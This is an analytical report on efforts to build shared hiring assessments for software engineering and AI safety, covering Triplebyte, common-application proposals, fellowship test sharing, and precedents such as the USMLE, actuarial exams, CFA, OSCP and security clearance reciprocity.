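Several groups have tried to build a permanent screen that many employers would accept. The largest was Triplebyte, a San Francisco company that tested software engineers and introduced the good ones to employers. It attracted many engineers, changed its business several times and closed in 2023. People in AI safety and in effective altruism, the movement behind many of the field's nonprofits, have proposed similar systems since at least 2022, but they have mostly built smaller things, such as directories and shared test scores.

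### Triplebyte

In the Software Engineering Daily interview *Culture Fit* (2017), Triplebyte co-founder Ammon Bartram said the company helped engineers find jobs, mainly at startups, and helped employers hire better. Engineers began with an online quiz. An undated Triplebyte company profile advertises a 30-minute multiple-choice version and a community of 200,000 engineers. People who passed the quiz had a two-hour remote interview with a Triplebyte interviewer, and those who did well could skip the first round at partner companies. According to a recollection in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 416*, these companies all trusted this one coding interview.

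The post *The Triplebyte data download doesn't give you all your data* describes Triplebyte's process from a candidate's side. It took three months from the quiz to the final negotiations, and Triplebyte's staff gave advice throughout. The candidate came away confident in the quality of everyone else who had passed, and an assessor needs employers to share that confidence. The candidate later complained that Triplebyte would not hand over all of their data.

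Employers used Triplebyte only to skip a first screen. They still held their own final interviews, so a mistake by Triplebyte usually wasted a few hours of their time rather than leading to a bad hire. Basic coding also suited a shared test, because startups need much the same skills.

Triplebyte ran its interview-based service from 2015 to about 2019. It then let go of its contract interviewers, some of whom felt badly treated, and tried to build a rival to LinkedIn in which profiles would show people's skills instead of their schools and employers. In 2020 it announced that it would make existing users' profiles public by default, although they had given it their information for a different purpose. This alarmed engineers who were looking for a new job without telling their current employer. In its apology, Triplebyte called the decision "not just a major mistake" but "a betrayal", and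 admitted that it had lost much of engineers' trust.

By 2022 Triplebyte's main product was Magnet, a tool that messaged candidates on employers' behalf. Late that year the company realised that its latest strategy was failing, and it no longer had enough money to try another. Karat, which conducts technical interviews for other companies, announced on 16 March 2023 that it was buying Triplebyte's assessment business.

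Karat bought Triplebyte's tests and library of questions, but not Magnet or the network of candidates, both of which closed at the end of the month. Karat's customers, which include Walmart and Roblox, pay it to interview their own applicants. Testing can therefore support an outside assessor's business, but Karat's model does little for a candidate who wants to take one result to several employers.

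Former Triplebyte staff blame employers' habits. The company's last head of product concluded that changing how companies hire is extremely difficult, even when nearly everyone dislikes the existing process. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that used to advertise Triplebyte, emphasises the company's many changes of direction, which eventually turned it into a different business. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has more reason to keep looking for a new product when its customers will not change their habits. Neither explanation involves the interview passing weak engineers. This is some evidence that an assessor can fail even with a good test, although former staff are not neutral judges of the test.

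Triplebyte's last head of product and other former employees founded Otherbranch in 2024 to revive Triplebyte's original idea of a shared first interview. Otherbranch works like a recruitment agency, except that it interviews everyone it recommends. It has no rights to Triplebyte's tests, and its founders had to win employers' trust from scratch. In April 2024 it was looking for its first customers among young startups that needed general software engineers, a narrower market than Triplebyte's.

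Interviewing.io, a similar company, also found candidates much more easily than it placed them. Azoulay, Reavis and King report in *Interviewing.io* (2023) that almost 20% of engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area opened an account within five years of its launch. The company hosted more than 37,000 mock interviews in that time, and nearly 100 engineers got jobs through its introductions. That is about one hire for every 370 mock interviews, although many users only wanted to practise, and hundreds found work in other ways. About 40% of the engineers hired through introductions were women, people of colour or from working-class backgrounds. This is encouraging for people whose CVs employers tend to overlook, but we can't tell how much difference the company made without a comparable figure for ordinary hiring.

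### Plans for a common application

In the spring of 2022, a major funder in effective altruism came close to paying for a common application, a single website where people could apply to many of the movement's organisations. The budget covered an architect, a developer and a coordinator, each on a salary of nearly $100,000. The funder also offered to connect the site to its own pool of candidates, which would have given the site good applicants from the start. The prospective founder withdrew for personal reasons, so the plan's failure doesn't show whether employers would have used the site.

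A public version of the plan, published that May, advised any new founder to postpone tests. For the first year or two, the team would run a simple website, talk to candidates and earn employers' trust. New quizzes and work trials would come later, because assessment is "deceptively hard to implement". Many engineers dislike the coding puzzles that technology companies set, and Triplebyte itself seemed to be giving assessment less weight. A central test could also lead people to believe that the field only wanted certain skills or backgrounds.

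The plan also identified a problem with sharing results. If ten excellent people narrowly miss out on a job, other employers would benefit from knowing their names, but those employers could also draw conclusions about anyone whose name is missing. The plan's goal was to share good news about candidates without hurting anyone else's chances, which it described as difficult.

The advice to wait before building tests was reasonable for a team that nobody yet trusted. Following it would also have made the service less useful, because a common form saves candidates some typing but leaves employers to do all their own testing.

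The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research, later looked into a "common pre-application" for AI safety. It would presumably have collected basic information before candidates filled out each employer's own form. BERI's interest was public by about 2024, but the idea does not seem to have gone further.

### What employers told Abraham Rowe

Abraham Rowe, a recruiter, came closer than anyone else to finding out whether employers would use a common application. In 2025 he explored the idea with a funder and surveyed several dozen organisations in effective altruism and AI safety. Candidates would apply once and choose which organisations could see their materials. Some would then have a screening interview or take a work test for their type of role. An organisation with a vacancy could choose from the people who had passed, without advertising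 the job or running its own first screen.

About 20 organisations said they would hire from a shared pool, at least for operations jobs. Interest was much lower for other roles. The organisations mainly wanted another source of candidates. They would still advertise their own vacancies, partly to attract a wider range of people, and put candidates from the pool through their own process.

Rowe used their answers to estimate how much staff time the service would save. The table also divides his totals among 20 organisations.

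| | With vetting | Application form only |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours saved per year, all organisations | 500–1,350 | about 250–675 |
| Average per organisation | 25–68 | about 13–34 |

He concluded that running the service well would take more hours than it saved. This is easy to believe. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the three staff in the 2022 plan would have worked about 5,400, at least four times Rowe's highest estimate of the savings.

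The savings were small partly because employers would keep their own application rounds. A common application would also attract more applicants, since applying would be easier and a generic description would make more people feel qualified. Without a particular job in mind, the assessor would spend time vetting people no employer wanted. A new assessor could reduce this waste by testing people only when several employers had similar vacancies.

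Employers also worried that if they all relied on a single assessor, they would all repeat its mistakes. Rowe thought an unknown founder would have very little credibility. He guessed that even his own company, with all its experience of hiring for other organisations, had only about half the credibility it needed. Most of the organisations that would have trusted its vetting had worked with it before and been happy with the result. Similarly, hiring managers told MATS that they trusted references from people whose judgement they had seen for themselves.

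Rowe's calculation includes only the time of the people running the service and of employers' staff. An operations candidate who applied for dozens of jobs noticed at least five AI-related organisations hiring for similar roles in the last quarter of 2025, all asking variations on the same questions. If the same 300 people applied for all five jobs and spent half an hour on each form, they would spend 750 hours in total. A single shared form would save them 600 of those hours, more than Rowe's lower estimate of what employers would save in a whole year. A funder who cared about candidates' time might therefore reach a different verdict. But all five employers would have to drop their own forms, which the organisations Rowe surveyed did not want to do.

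Rowe's explanation for the disagreement is that candidates want to fix a process that is bad for them, while employers want to save time. A common application that mainly helps candidates can still be worthwhile, but employers have little reason to pay for it or change how they hire.

High Impact Professionals, a nonprofit that helps experienced people move into work with a large social benefit, discussed a common application with Rowe's company and Coefficient Giving, the large funder. They agreed that it would be extremely hard to do well, even for operations jobs, because organisations want very different things from people with the same job title. The candidate who had made dozens of applications disagreed, at least about the first stage, where every employer seemed to want clear writing and organised thinking. Both views may be right, since employers can ask similar questions and still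 look for different things in the answers.

A more ambitious proposal from 2026 would have several organisations fill their jobs through a single hiring round. A panel, helped by a language model, would select exactly as many people as there were vacancies and assign each to an organisation. The organisations would promise not to recruit elsewhere in the meantime. An outside panel would thus decide whom they hired, whereas the employers in Rowe's survey had been unwilling to give up even their own application forms.

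### Passing on finalists

Employers already share some of what they learn about candidates, usually by email. Rowe gets three to five messages a month asking if he knows anyone suitable for a job. He often replies with the names of people who were nearly hired in a similar round and agreed to let him pass on their details. This takes a few minutes and relies on a judgement that somebody has already made.

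Sharing between employers only helps candidates whose assessors happen to get an email from another employer with a suitable job. Many application forms include a box that candidates can tick to let the employer share their materials with other organisations. The operations candidate ticked it every time and never heard from another employer as a result. After filling a job, employers are usually busy with the person they hired, and few have staff whose job is to place the other strong finalists.

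High Impact Professionals has a talent directory that lists the organisations where candidates reached the final stage of hiring, if the candidates consent. An employer can search it without knowing whom to ask.

A finalist place is harder to inflate than a reference. The employer chose its finalists when it was seriously considering hiring them, so it had no reason to be generous. It also spent hours testing them, so the record is based on more testing than a course certificate is. But a finalist place doesn't show which skills impressed the employer or why it chose somebody else. If a person has been a finalist five times and never got the job, other employers may suspect a hidden weakness, even though bad luck is a reasonable explanation in a field where 20 people in a round can look ready for the job. A short comment from the employer would help, but it would take more of the employer's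 time and give it more reason to worry about a complaint.

Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, is building a larger database called Talent Commons. It holds information about job applicants and people who have taken part in training programmes, again with their consent. Candidates can see their whole profile, add to it and leave the database at any time. Kairos is piloting the database with several American organisations that train and support newcomers, and wants it to become the usual place to look for candidates for jobs and programmes. Kairos may later add a single application system for research programmes.

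Kairos has a better chance of keeping its service running than the earlier projects had. Coefficient Giving has granted it $50 million for two years of work, including Talent Commons, so the database doesn't have to earn fees from employers. Thousands of people apply to Kairos's own programmes, so it can supply many of the first profiles. Employers can also use the database without dropping any of their tests.

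Kairos has not yet reported how many hires the pilot has led to. It also runs training programmes and judges them partly by how many participants find jobs, so it has a reason to present its own participants favourably. Letting candidates read their profiles protects them from mistakes and unfair remarks, but it may discourage mentors from writing anything critical. Employers may therefore use Talent Commons to find candidates but still phone the mentors to ask how good they are.

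### Shared tests in research fellowships

Fellowships share more of their screening than employers of permanent staff do. MATS works like a common application, because people apply once and mentors from many organisations can then consider them. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant from the summer of 2026 describes applying to nine streams, including ones at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The initial application took two hours and MATS's two central tests took about four. Without MATS, nine separate programmes might each have required a similar application and tests.

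But those six hours were only about a sixth of the total. The streams' own questions took 20 to 25 hours, and preparing for an interview with OpenAI took another ten. Even within one programme, mentors wanted to see how applicants thought about the mentors' own research areas.

OpenAI's stream accepted this person despite a score of 435 out of 600 on the central coding test, which seemed to be among the lowest scores that applicants reported online. The interviewer asked for a short presentation on a research paper, and the applicant thought the invitation had come mainly because of a written answer about research. OpenAI's own Safety Fellowship and Astra, the fellowship at the Constellation research centre, had already rejected the same person. If all these programmes had relied on one shared verdict, the first rejection could have kept this person out of all of them.

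In the blog post *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports that Astra accepted the CodeSignal score and references from their MATS application. They therefore didn't have to take a two-hour test for Astra, and their two referees didn't have to write again. An applicant to an earlier mentored research programme likewise submitted a CodeSignal score from an application to Anthropic instead of retaking the test.

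Astra still did a lot of its own testing. yeedrag spent five hours on a research assessment, about seven on work tests set by Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and half an hour in an interview with Google DeepMind. Two other programmes set different coding tests. yeedrag estimates that the seven applications took about 61 hours, so sharing the CodeSignal score saved about 3%. MATS rejected yeedrag and Astra made an offer, although both had seen the same perfect CodeSignal score.

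The five-hour take-home test at MATS is the clearest case of two competing labs sharing a longer assessment. Mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI chose fellows together for the summer 2026 cohort through Megastream. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes a shared application in which each applicant was considered for every mentor in the group. The mentors reviewed about 600 applicants and sent the test to roughly 80 to 112. Nobody has yet shown that the test predicts how well fellows do.

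MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program (AFP) do not appear to share the Megastream test. MATS describes AFP as a parallel programme that also considered some MATS applicants. People being considered only for AFP did not take the test. MATS keeps the scores in a table named "AFP -> MATS Decisions", so the two programmes probably exchanged some information about applicants. Anthropic has separately advertised a five-hour take-home project for AFP, followed by a 30-minute review. The project and the Megastream test may have material in common, since they are the same length and Anthropic helped to run Megastream. But neither programme says that it accepts the other's results.

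Anthropic and OpenAI no longer select MATS fellows together. For the following cohort, MATS's *Anthropic* page lists only Anthropic mentors, who share one application, and OpenAI has its own stream. The applicant OpenAI accepted that summer describes a 25-minute interview and no take-home test. MATS gives no reason for the change. The labs may have wanted different people, or may have had enough mentors to run separate streams.

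Constellation is more likely than MATS to share a take-home test between fellowships, because it handles applications to both Astra and Anthropic's programme. Its *Astra Fellowship* page lists mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI who take part through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation also helps to run. Astra's research assessment, with five hours of work and a 30-minute presentation, closely resembles the take-home project that Anthropic advertised. Someone applying to both Astra and Anthropic's programme might need to do only one assessment, though Constellation does not say so publicly.

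Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* also still encourages applicants to name a referee from Constellation's own network where possible, one of the practices that make hiring in the field hard for outsiders. Anthropic may want less sharing in future. By May 2026 its fellowship included projects on making AI more capable as well as on safety. The applications all went through one portal, but Anthropic was working to separate them.

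### How far employers relied on each project

The table arranges these projects by how much an employer or fellowship would rely on the outside assessment.

| Project | Level of reliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Email referrals and the High Impact Professionals directory | Finding candidates | In use |
| Talent Commons | Finding candidates | Pilot under way |
| Triplebyte | Skipping a first screen | Closed in 2023 |
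| Rowe's common application | Skipping a first screen | Not built |
| Coding score shared by MATS and Astra | Replacing a test | Used for places in early 2026 |
| Megastream take-home test | Replacing a test | Used in 2026, before the labs' streams separated |
| Pooled hiring round | Deciding the hire | Only proposed |

Projects that only help employers find candidates are the easiest to keep going, because nobody has to change how they hire. Among the other projects, those that required employers to rely more on shared screening were not always less likely to work. MATS and Astra shared a test, while Rowe could not make a case for the common application, which required less reliance.

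The two fellowships had unusually favourable conditions. They were recruiting at the same time, so the scores were only weeks old. CodeSignal marked the test, so Astra did not have to trust MATS's judgement. Each programme could also still decide how much weight to give the score. Anthropic and OpenAI mentors likewise used the Megastream test to choose fellows for a stream that the two companies ran jointly. Triplebyte and Rowe had the harder task of persuading each employer to trust somebody else's interviewers.

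Organisations could copy the fellowships without setting up a new assessor. The five that were hiring for similar operations roles in late 2025 could have agreed on one work test, shared the marking and then held their own interviews. Candidates would have taken one test instead of up to five, and each organisation would have known what the test involved because it had helped to write it. Someone would still have had to notice that the vacancies overlapped, and the employers would have had to coordinate their deadlines.

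The shared tests that actually ran were all for temporary fellowship places, not for permanent jobs.

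## How credentials in other fields came to be trusted

Employers in several other fields rely on outside assessments when they fill permanent jobs. The table compares five cases in which they began doing so for different reasons.

| Credential | Who runs the assessment | Main reason employers accept it | Time to wide acceptance | Evidence that it predicts performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | A nonprofit and the federation of state medical boards | Doctors need a licence | 76 years from the first voluntary exam to a single national one | Patients of high scorers die slightly less often |
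| Actuarial exams | The profession's own societies | The people who hire actuaries are often actuaries | Several decades | Little published |
| Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter | An association of investment professionals | Many managers hold it | Several decades | Thin and mixed |
| Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) | A private company | The exam resembles the job | About a decade | Little published |
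| US security clearance | Various federal agencies | Agencies must accept each other's decisions | Still incomplete 22 years after the law | No reliable data |

### Doctors: an exam backed by law

In the early twentieth century, every American state medical board wrote its own licensing exam, and few boards recognised each other's. A doctor who moved to another state could face the whole process again, much as an applicant does now at each AI safety employer. In 1915 the physician William Rodman founded the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) to run a single exam, which he wanted to be so demanding that every state would accept it. Some state boards objected because they feared losing their power to decide who could practise, as Chaudhry and Johnson (2014) recount in *A Century of Collaboration*.

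Rodman therefore made the exam voluntary, according to WHYY's *100 years later, medical licensing exam still a herculean task*. The US military supported it early on because a good test might identify the best doctors for the First World War. Ten candidates took the first exam in 1916. It combined essays, oral questions and a bedside test.

Rodman also gave the state boards a say. Their federation had a representative on the NBME's original board of 15. Walter Bierring, one of the federation's leaders, served on the NBME's board for 27 years. In the early 1950s, some state officials were sceptical of the NBME's plan to adopt multiple-choice questions, and Bierring advised the NBME to set up a committee to explain the change to them. By the mid-1980s, 32 people had served in the leadership of both organisations. Chaudhry and Johnson both worked for the federation and were writing for an anniversary,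 so they may make the relationship sound smoother than it was.

The state boards also had a practical reason to cooperate, because by the 1960s a good exam needed testing specialists and few boards could afford them. The federation asked the NBME to help build a common exam that the boards could use and influence. *The United States Medical Licensing Examination* explains that several licensing exams still existed in 1988, when three organisations sponsored a task force on replacing them with one. The result was the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), first used in 1992. The NBME says all state boards accept it.

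The NBME needed the agreement of about fifty state boards rather than every hospital, because hospitals could legally hire only doctors those boards had licensed. An AI safety assessor has no such law to rely on. It might still benefit from the pressure that brought the boards together, because small safety organisations will find it increasingly expensive to write tests that AI can't pass.

### Exam scores and patients' deaths

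The USMLE has the best evidence of any credential in the table. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) studied 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019. The patients had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease, and about 2.7% died in hospital. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's average exam score was associated with 6% lower odds of death, after adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals. At the average death rate, that is about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.9.

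The effect is small for any one patient but could matter over a doctor's career. It may not be causal, since hospitals don't assign patients to doctors at random. The researchers worked at the NBME, which has an interest in the answer. An earlier study found nearly the same effect but used the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. On the other hand, doctors who failed the exam never got a licence and are missing from the data, which probably makes the exam look less predictive than it is.

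The same analysis found that, among doctors with similar exam scores, patients of internationally trained doctors had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates. A hospital that assumed American graduates were better doctors would have been wrong, at least on this measure. This is a reason to test people from unfamiliar backgrounds instead of guessing their ability from where they trained. In AI safety, that includes career changers, whose credentials employers struggle to interpret.

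This evidence came too late to explain why anyone first accepted the USMLE. The oldest patient-outcome study that Abulela and colleagues cite is from 2014, when state boards had already used the exam for 22 years.

### When residency programmes turned a licensing exam into a ranking

Step 1, the first part of the USMLE, was meant to help decide who was fit to practise, but residency programmes also used its three-digit score to choose whom to interview. In a 2020 survey, programme directors named the score more often than any other factor in that choice, according to *Medical Students' Attitudes Towards Research Participation*. The score was convenient because every applicant had one and the number of applications kept growing.

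Step 1 switched from scores to pass/fail in January 2022, partly to encourage programmes to consider the whole applicant. Many directors disliked the change. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* notes that low Step 1 scores are associated with later failure in specialty exams, and that the body overseeing residencies tracks each programme's pass rate in those exams. The change therefore removed a warning about applicants who might lower that rate.

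Directors still had numerical scores from another part of the exam, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge. *Predicting Step 2 CK Performance Using Automated Feature Selection and Nested Cross-Validation* reports that in 2022, 96% of directors found these scores informative when choosing whom to interview, up two percentage points from a year earlier for American graduates and six for international ones. *Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties* shows that in Texas data from 2018 to 2024, Step 2 scores predicted interviews in every specialty examined, although honours in clinical placements were the strongest predictor in most.

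An AI safety assessor would also have difficulty controlling how employers use its results. If it publishes exact scores, an employer with hundreds of applications may rank people by meaningless differences. If it reports only a pass, the employer still has to choose among those who passed and may judge them by their universities or previous employers. A reasonable compromise would be to report results in a few broad bands and state how much scores vary by chance.

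### A study that found almost no link with performance

Residency programmes have little evidence that the information they use to rank applicants predicts who will be a good resident. USMLE scores predict later exam results well but supervisors' ratings less well, according to *The association of USMLE Step 1 and Step 2 CK scores*. *A Critical Disconnect* (Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, 2020) compared the whole range of selection data in five emergency medicine programmes with ratings of 23 skills at the end of the first year. The data included exam scores, grades, honours, the specialty's standardised reference letter and each applicant's place on the programme's rank list.

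Almost nothing predicted the ratings. The standardised letter had a small positive relation with one skill, managing anaesthesia and pain, but that relation disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of combinations they had tested. Residents who scored one standard deviation higher on Step 2 were rated an average of 0.08 points higher for medical knowledge. Programmes usually give these ratings in half-point steps, so a resident would need to score about six standard deviations higher to move up one step.

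This doesn't show that programmes could have chosen residents at random. Only 213 residents had complete records, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.19 but not a much weaker one. All of them had already passed a demanding selection, which can hide a test's predictive value. The residents' own programmes rated them, and ratings differed significantly between programmes. The mortality study could detect a small effect because it analysed thousands of deaths and didn't depend on a supervisor's opinion.

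An AI safety assessor's first validation study would be much more like the one with 213 residents, and it might lead employers to abandon a moderately good test.

A respected exam can also add little to what an institution already knows. In *Evaluating the Influence of MCAT Scores on Medical Student Selection and Performance*, Cherfane, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) studied 349 students admitted to a medical school in Lebanon. The school's admission score, about a third of which came from the MCAT, a standard American entrance exam, had a correlation of 0.63 with later grades. A score based only on university grades and interviews did almost as well, at 0.62, and predicted clinical skills better (0.48 against 0.37). The study covered only one school, and because the school had used the exam to choose these students, the exam might have been more useful across all applicants.

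### Actuaries: examined by the people who hire them

Actuaries estimate the cost of future risks for insurers and pension funds. Their professional societies have set exams since the nineteenth century. In North America, the Society of Actuaries examines most actuaries who work in life and health insurance and pensions. Candidates usually take the first exams, on probability and financial mathematics, while they are still students. Employers often hire people who have passed one or two, then give them paid time to study and a raise for each additional exam they pass. Reaching the highest level commonly takes seven years or more.

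Practising actuaries volunteer to write and mark the profession's exams. A hiring manager has often taken the same exams and remembers how hard they were. A pass therefore works somewhat like a reference from someone whose standards everyone in the profession knows. The exam can replace part of an insurer's own testing, since the insurer has little reason to test a candidate on probability again.

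American law also guarantees some demand for the actuarial qualification. Insurers must file a formal opinion on whether they have set aside enough money for future claims, and a qualified actuary has to sign it. This doesn't explain why employers use the early exams to choose junior staff, who can't yet sign these opinions.

There is little public evidence on how well exam results predict an actuary's performance. Employers seem satisfied because the content is relevant and they have seen generations of people pass. Much of the content, such as compound interest, also changes slowly. The Society of Actuaries added an exam on statistical prediction with large datasets in 2018, years after many insurers had started using such methods. That kind of delay is tolerable when most of the syllabus stays useful, but in AI safety a skill could be obsolete before there was an exam to test it.

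### The CFA charter: adopted without a licence

The CFA charter is a better precedent for the labs because no law requires investment analysts to have it. The investor Benjamin Graham argued in 1945 that analysts should have a professional rating. Societies of analysts eventually created one, and 284 candidates took the first exam in 1963. About 200,000 people now hold the charter, which requires several years of relevant work experience and passing three exams, each needing roughly 300 hours of study.

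The charter spread as analysts who had earned it became managers. They knew what it involved and asked for it in job advertisements, which gave more young analysts a reason to take the exams. Many employers also pay the fees. Regulators later gave the charter only limited recognition. In the United States, for example, people who have passed the first two levels can skip part of a separate exam for research analysts.

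Employers use the CFA charter as evidence of knowledge and persistence, but they still interview candidates and check their records. Studies of whether charterholders do better work have had mixed results. In 2009 the accounting researchers Gus De Franco and Yibin Zhou reported that charterholders published timelier earnings forecasts than other analysts. But analysts choose whether to take the exams, so it is hard to separate what the course taught them from the ability and ambition they already had.

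Trust in MATS may already be spreading in a similar way, since most of its alumni stay in the field and some will end up hiring. A manager who went through the fellowship will know how to judge a mentor's praise. But this process took decades in finance, where the CFA charter suited many similar jobs at banks and fund managers. AI safety jobs are too varied for a single exam, and each separate exam would have far fewer candidates than the CFA did once it was established.

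### OSCP: a practical exam in a fast-changing field

OSCP is the closest of these credentials to a work test. Penetration testers are paid to break into a client's computer systems and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. Offensive Security, now called OffSec, began certifying them in the late 2000s. Candidates get almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines on a private network, and another day to write a report explaining how they did it. They need 70 of 100 points to pass.

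Most of the marking on the OSCP exam is objective. Each machine contains hidden files that candidates can read only after breaking in, and candidates must write a report that explains their steps clearly enough for someone else to repeat them. A hiring manager who does this work can quickly see why the exam is relevant. Within about a decade, job advertisements commonly asked for OSCP, even though no law or professional society backed it, there was no published proof that it predicts job performance, and employers had no formal role in running it.

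This is encouraging for an AI safety assessor because it shows that a realistic task can win acceptance faster than a broad written exam. OSCP also has a modest role in hiring. It shows basic practical ability, and employers can still ask about a candidate's experience, judgement and work with clients.

OffSec has had to change the exam repeatedly. It began supervising candidates by webcam and screen sharing in 2018, and in 2019 someone published solutions to exam machines online. In 2022 it gave more weight to attacks on the kind of linked Windows network that most companies use. Since November 2024, people who pass also receive a second version of the credential, OSCP+, which expires after three years unless they renew it. The original never expires, so an "OSCP" on a CV may come from a much older version of the exam.

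OffSec's exam was easy to trust because its tasks, such as finding a hidden file, have checkable answers. AI threatens that trust because models have improved fastest on this kind of task. OffSec lets candidates consult notes and the web but bans AI chatbots, and it relies on supervision to show that candidates did the work themselves. An AI safety assessor that copied the format would rely on supervision just as heavily, and its results would probably stay valid for less than three years.

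### Federal agencies that must accept each other's checks

US federal agencies have been required to trust outside assessments for more than twenty years. Before people can see classified information, investigators look into their past and an official decides whether to grant a security clearance. A 2004 law included rules on accepting other agencies' clearances, known as reciprocity, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

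Accepting an existing clearance saves a lot of time. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says investigations for the most sensitive posts take about 60 days, down from 157. A person who already has a clearance and moves within the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) waits up to two days for the new office to accept it.

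Officials who oversee the system nevertheless told GAO auditors that some agencies broke the rules by repeating investigations or judging the same evidence again, because they thought other agencies accepted too much risk. The auditors' report, *Federal Workforce* (2024), also surveyed 31 agencies about how often distrust of other agencies' procedures affected their decisions to accept a clearance. Twelve answered "rarely", four "sometimes" and one "often".

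Some of the distrust concerned real differences in procedure. One agency objected that others would grant access to highly sensitive intelligence without a clean lie-detector result. Another thought officials elsewhere might apply the common guidelines inconsistently. Agencies responded by asking for another lie-detector test, a new interview or more detail about the original investigation. *Security Clearance Reciprocity Obstacles and Opportunities*, a paper from the industry association INSA, reports that some agencies judge the same investigation twice, once for each of two levels of access, even though both levels use the same standard.

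We can't tell how common these repeated checks are. GAO did not choose its 31 agencies to be representative, and most of those that reported distrust said it rarely mattered. More than half of the contractors GAO surveyed were satisfied with the process. The government has no reliable count of how often agencies accept each other's clearances. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the clearance data GAO checked for 2024 was not reliable enough. The Performance Accountability Council still measures transfer times only inside the Department of War.

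Poor records cause some of the extra checks. Twenty-eight of the 31 agencies said the shared databases sometimes lacked information they needed, and 26 had found errors. For some decisions about fitness for a job, the databases show whether the outcome was favourable but not the person's duties. An old conviction might not matter for an office job but could rule someone out of police work, so the new agency has to request the file. An AI safety employer that received only the word "pass" would have the same problem. If it could also see the candidate's work and the marking scheme, it would have less reason to repeat the test.

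Agencies also have an incentive to be cautious, and no database can remove it. An agency that lets in a spy will take much of the blame, even if another agency did the investigation. When the overseers find an agency refusing valid clearances, they explain the rules and try to overcome its reluctance. In 2024 GAO recommended that the overseers make a plan to address the causes of distrust. According to GAO's later account, they replied that existing policies already amounted to such a plan.

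### Shared lists of tested candidates

The federal government also shares lists of people who have passed a skills assessment. In 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, used such lists for Tech Force, a programme that places technologists in agencies for two years. Nearly 10,000 people applied. Those on the lists had passed a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates for agencies to consider* (2026). Agencies could then interview candidates again to see whether they were a good fit.

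FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reports that the first two lists contained about 550 people and that OPM soon sent out a third. By 18 November, Tech Force had about 500 engineers, roughly half of its initial goal of 1,000 (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026)). This is a substantial number of jobs to fill through a shared screen, and more than any similar project in AI safety has filled. It also shows that an employer can let someone else do the early testing and do only the final interview itself.

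Federal agencies don't always use the lists of tested candidates they receive. According to *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, agencies usually run their own interviews on their own timetables after receiving a list, and some hire nobody even after saying they would. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wants 60% of federal hiring opportunities to go through shared lists within a few years, but its director said in March that the government was "nowhere near that today". An OPM memo tells agency leaders to require their hiring teams to look at existing lists before recruiting again, which suggests that many teams don't do so on their own.

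Agencies have also been slow to share their own lists. OPM built a database for sharing them in 2023, but it depended on agencies choosing to add candidates (GovExec, *OPM unveils its latest tool to accelerate the federal hiring process*, 2023). An agency that adds a list does some extra work, and other agencies get most of the benefit. AI safety employers face the same choice when deciding whether to share the names of finalists they nearly hired.

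The shared assessments had an advantage that an AI safety assessor would lack, because many agencies had previously screened applicants with questionnaires that asked them to rate their own skills. OPM's *Trust, but Verify* describes how OPM ended this practice and expanded its standard tests in March 2026. Almost any competent test is better than self-ratings, but a lab that already sets its own coding tasks and holds hours of interviews would gain much less from an outside assessment.

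The Presidential Management Fellows Program, which the career changers' interviewee praised as a free ticket into government, lasted much longer. It began in 1977 under a slightly different name, and President Trump ended it by executive order in February 2025. Its national assessment narrowed thousands of applicants with graduate degrees to a short list of finalists. Agencies could hire finalists without the usual competition, but they did not have to. Finalists normally had a year to find an agency that wanted them, and many never did.

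### Employers' part in running the assessment

AI safety could most easily copy how doctors and actuaries involve the people who rely on exam results. State boards had a seat at the NBME from the beginning, and working actuaries write the actuarial exams. Federal agencies, by contrast, have to accept other agencies' investigations, and their distrust is mostly about how those agencies did the work.

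Labs have already cooperated in this way on a small scale, with the Megastream take-home test. A permanent assessor could ask researchers from several labs and safety organisations to write tasks, agree on marking schemes and mark a sample of anonymised answers. Those labs would then know what standard a candidate had to meet to pass, because they had helped to set it.

This could favour the biggest employers. A lab can spare a researcher for a few days, but a safety organisation with only one senior researcher may not be able to, and the tests could gradually come to suit the labs' needs. OSCP shows that employers don't need formal representation if they can see that the task resembles the work. An assessor could therefore publish old tasks with marked answers, so that small organisations can judge them without joining a committee.

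### A body of knowledge that lasts

AI safety differs most from the older professions in how quickly its skills change. Much of what medical students and trainee actuaries learn will still be useful in twenty years. In AI safety, the skills employers want can change within a year or two, and a test can become obsolete even sooner, as Anthropic's second take-home did. An assessor that chose the right skills today would still need to replace many of its tasks before the first candidates had finished a two-year contract.

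Some of the necessary knowledge changes more slowly than coding tools, including statistics, basic machine learning theory and the principles of computer security. Researchers still have to recognise when a comparison lacks a control group, when a sample is too small and when a measurement doesn't match the claim it is meant to support. An exam on this material could stay useful for several years. It would probably suit a first screen, but spotting a bad experiment is only part of being able to design a good one.

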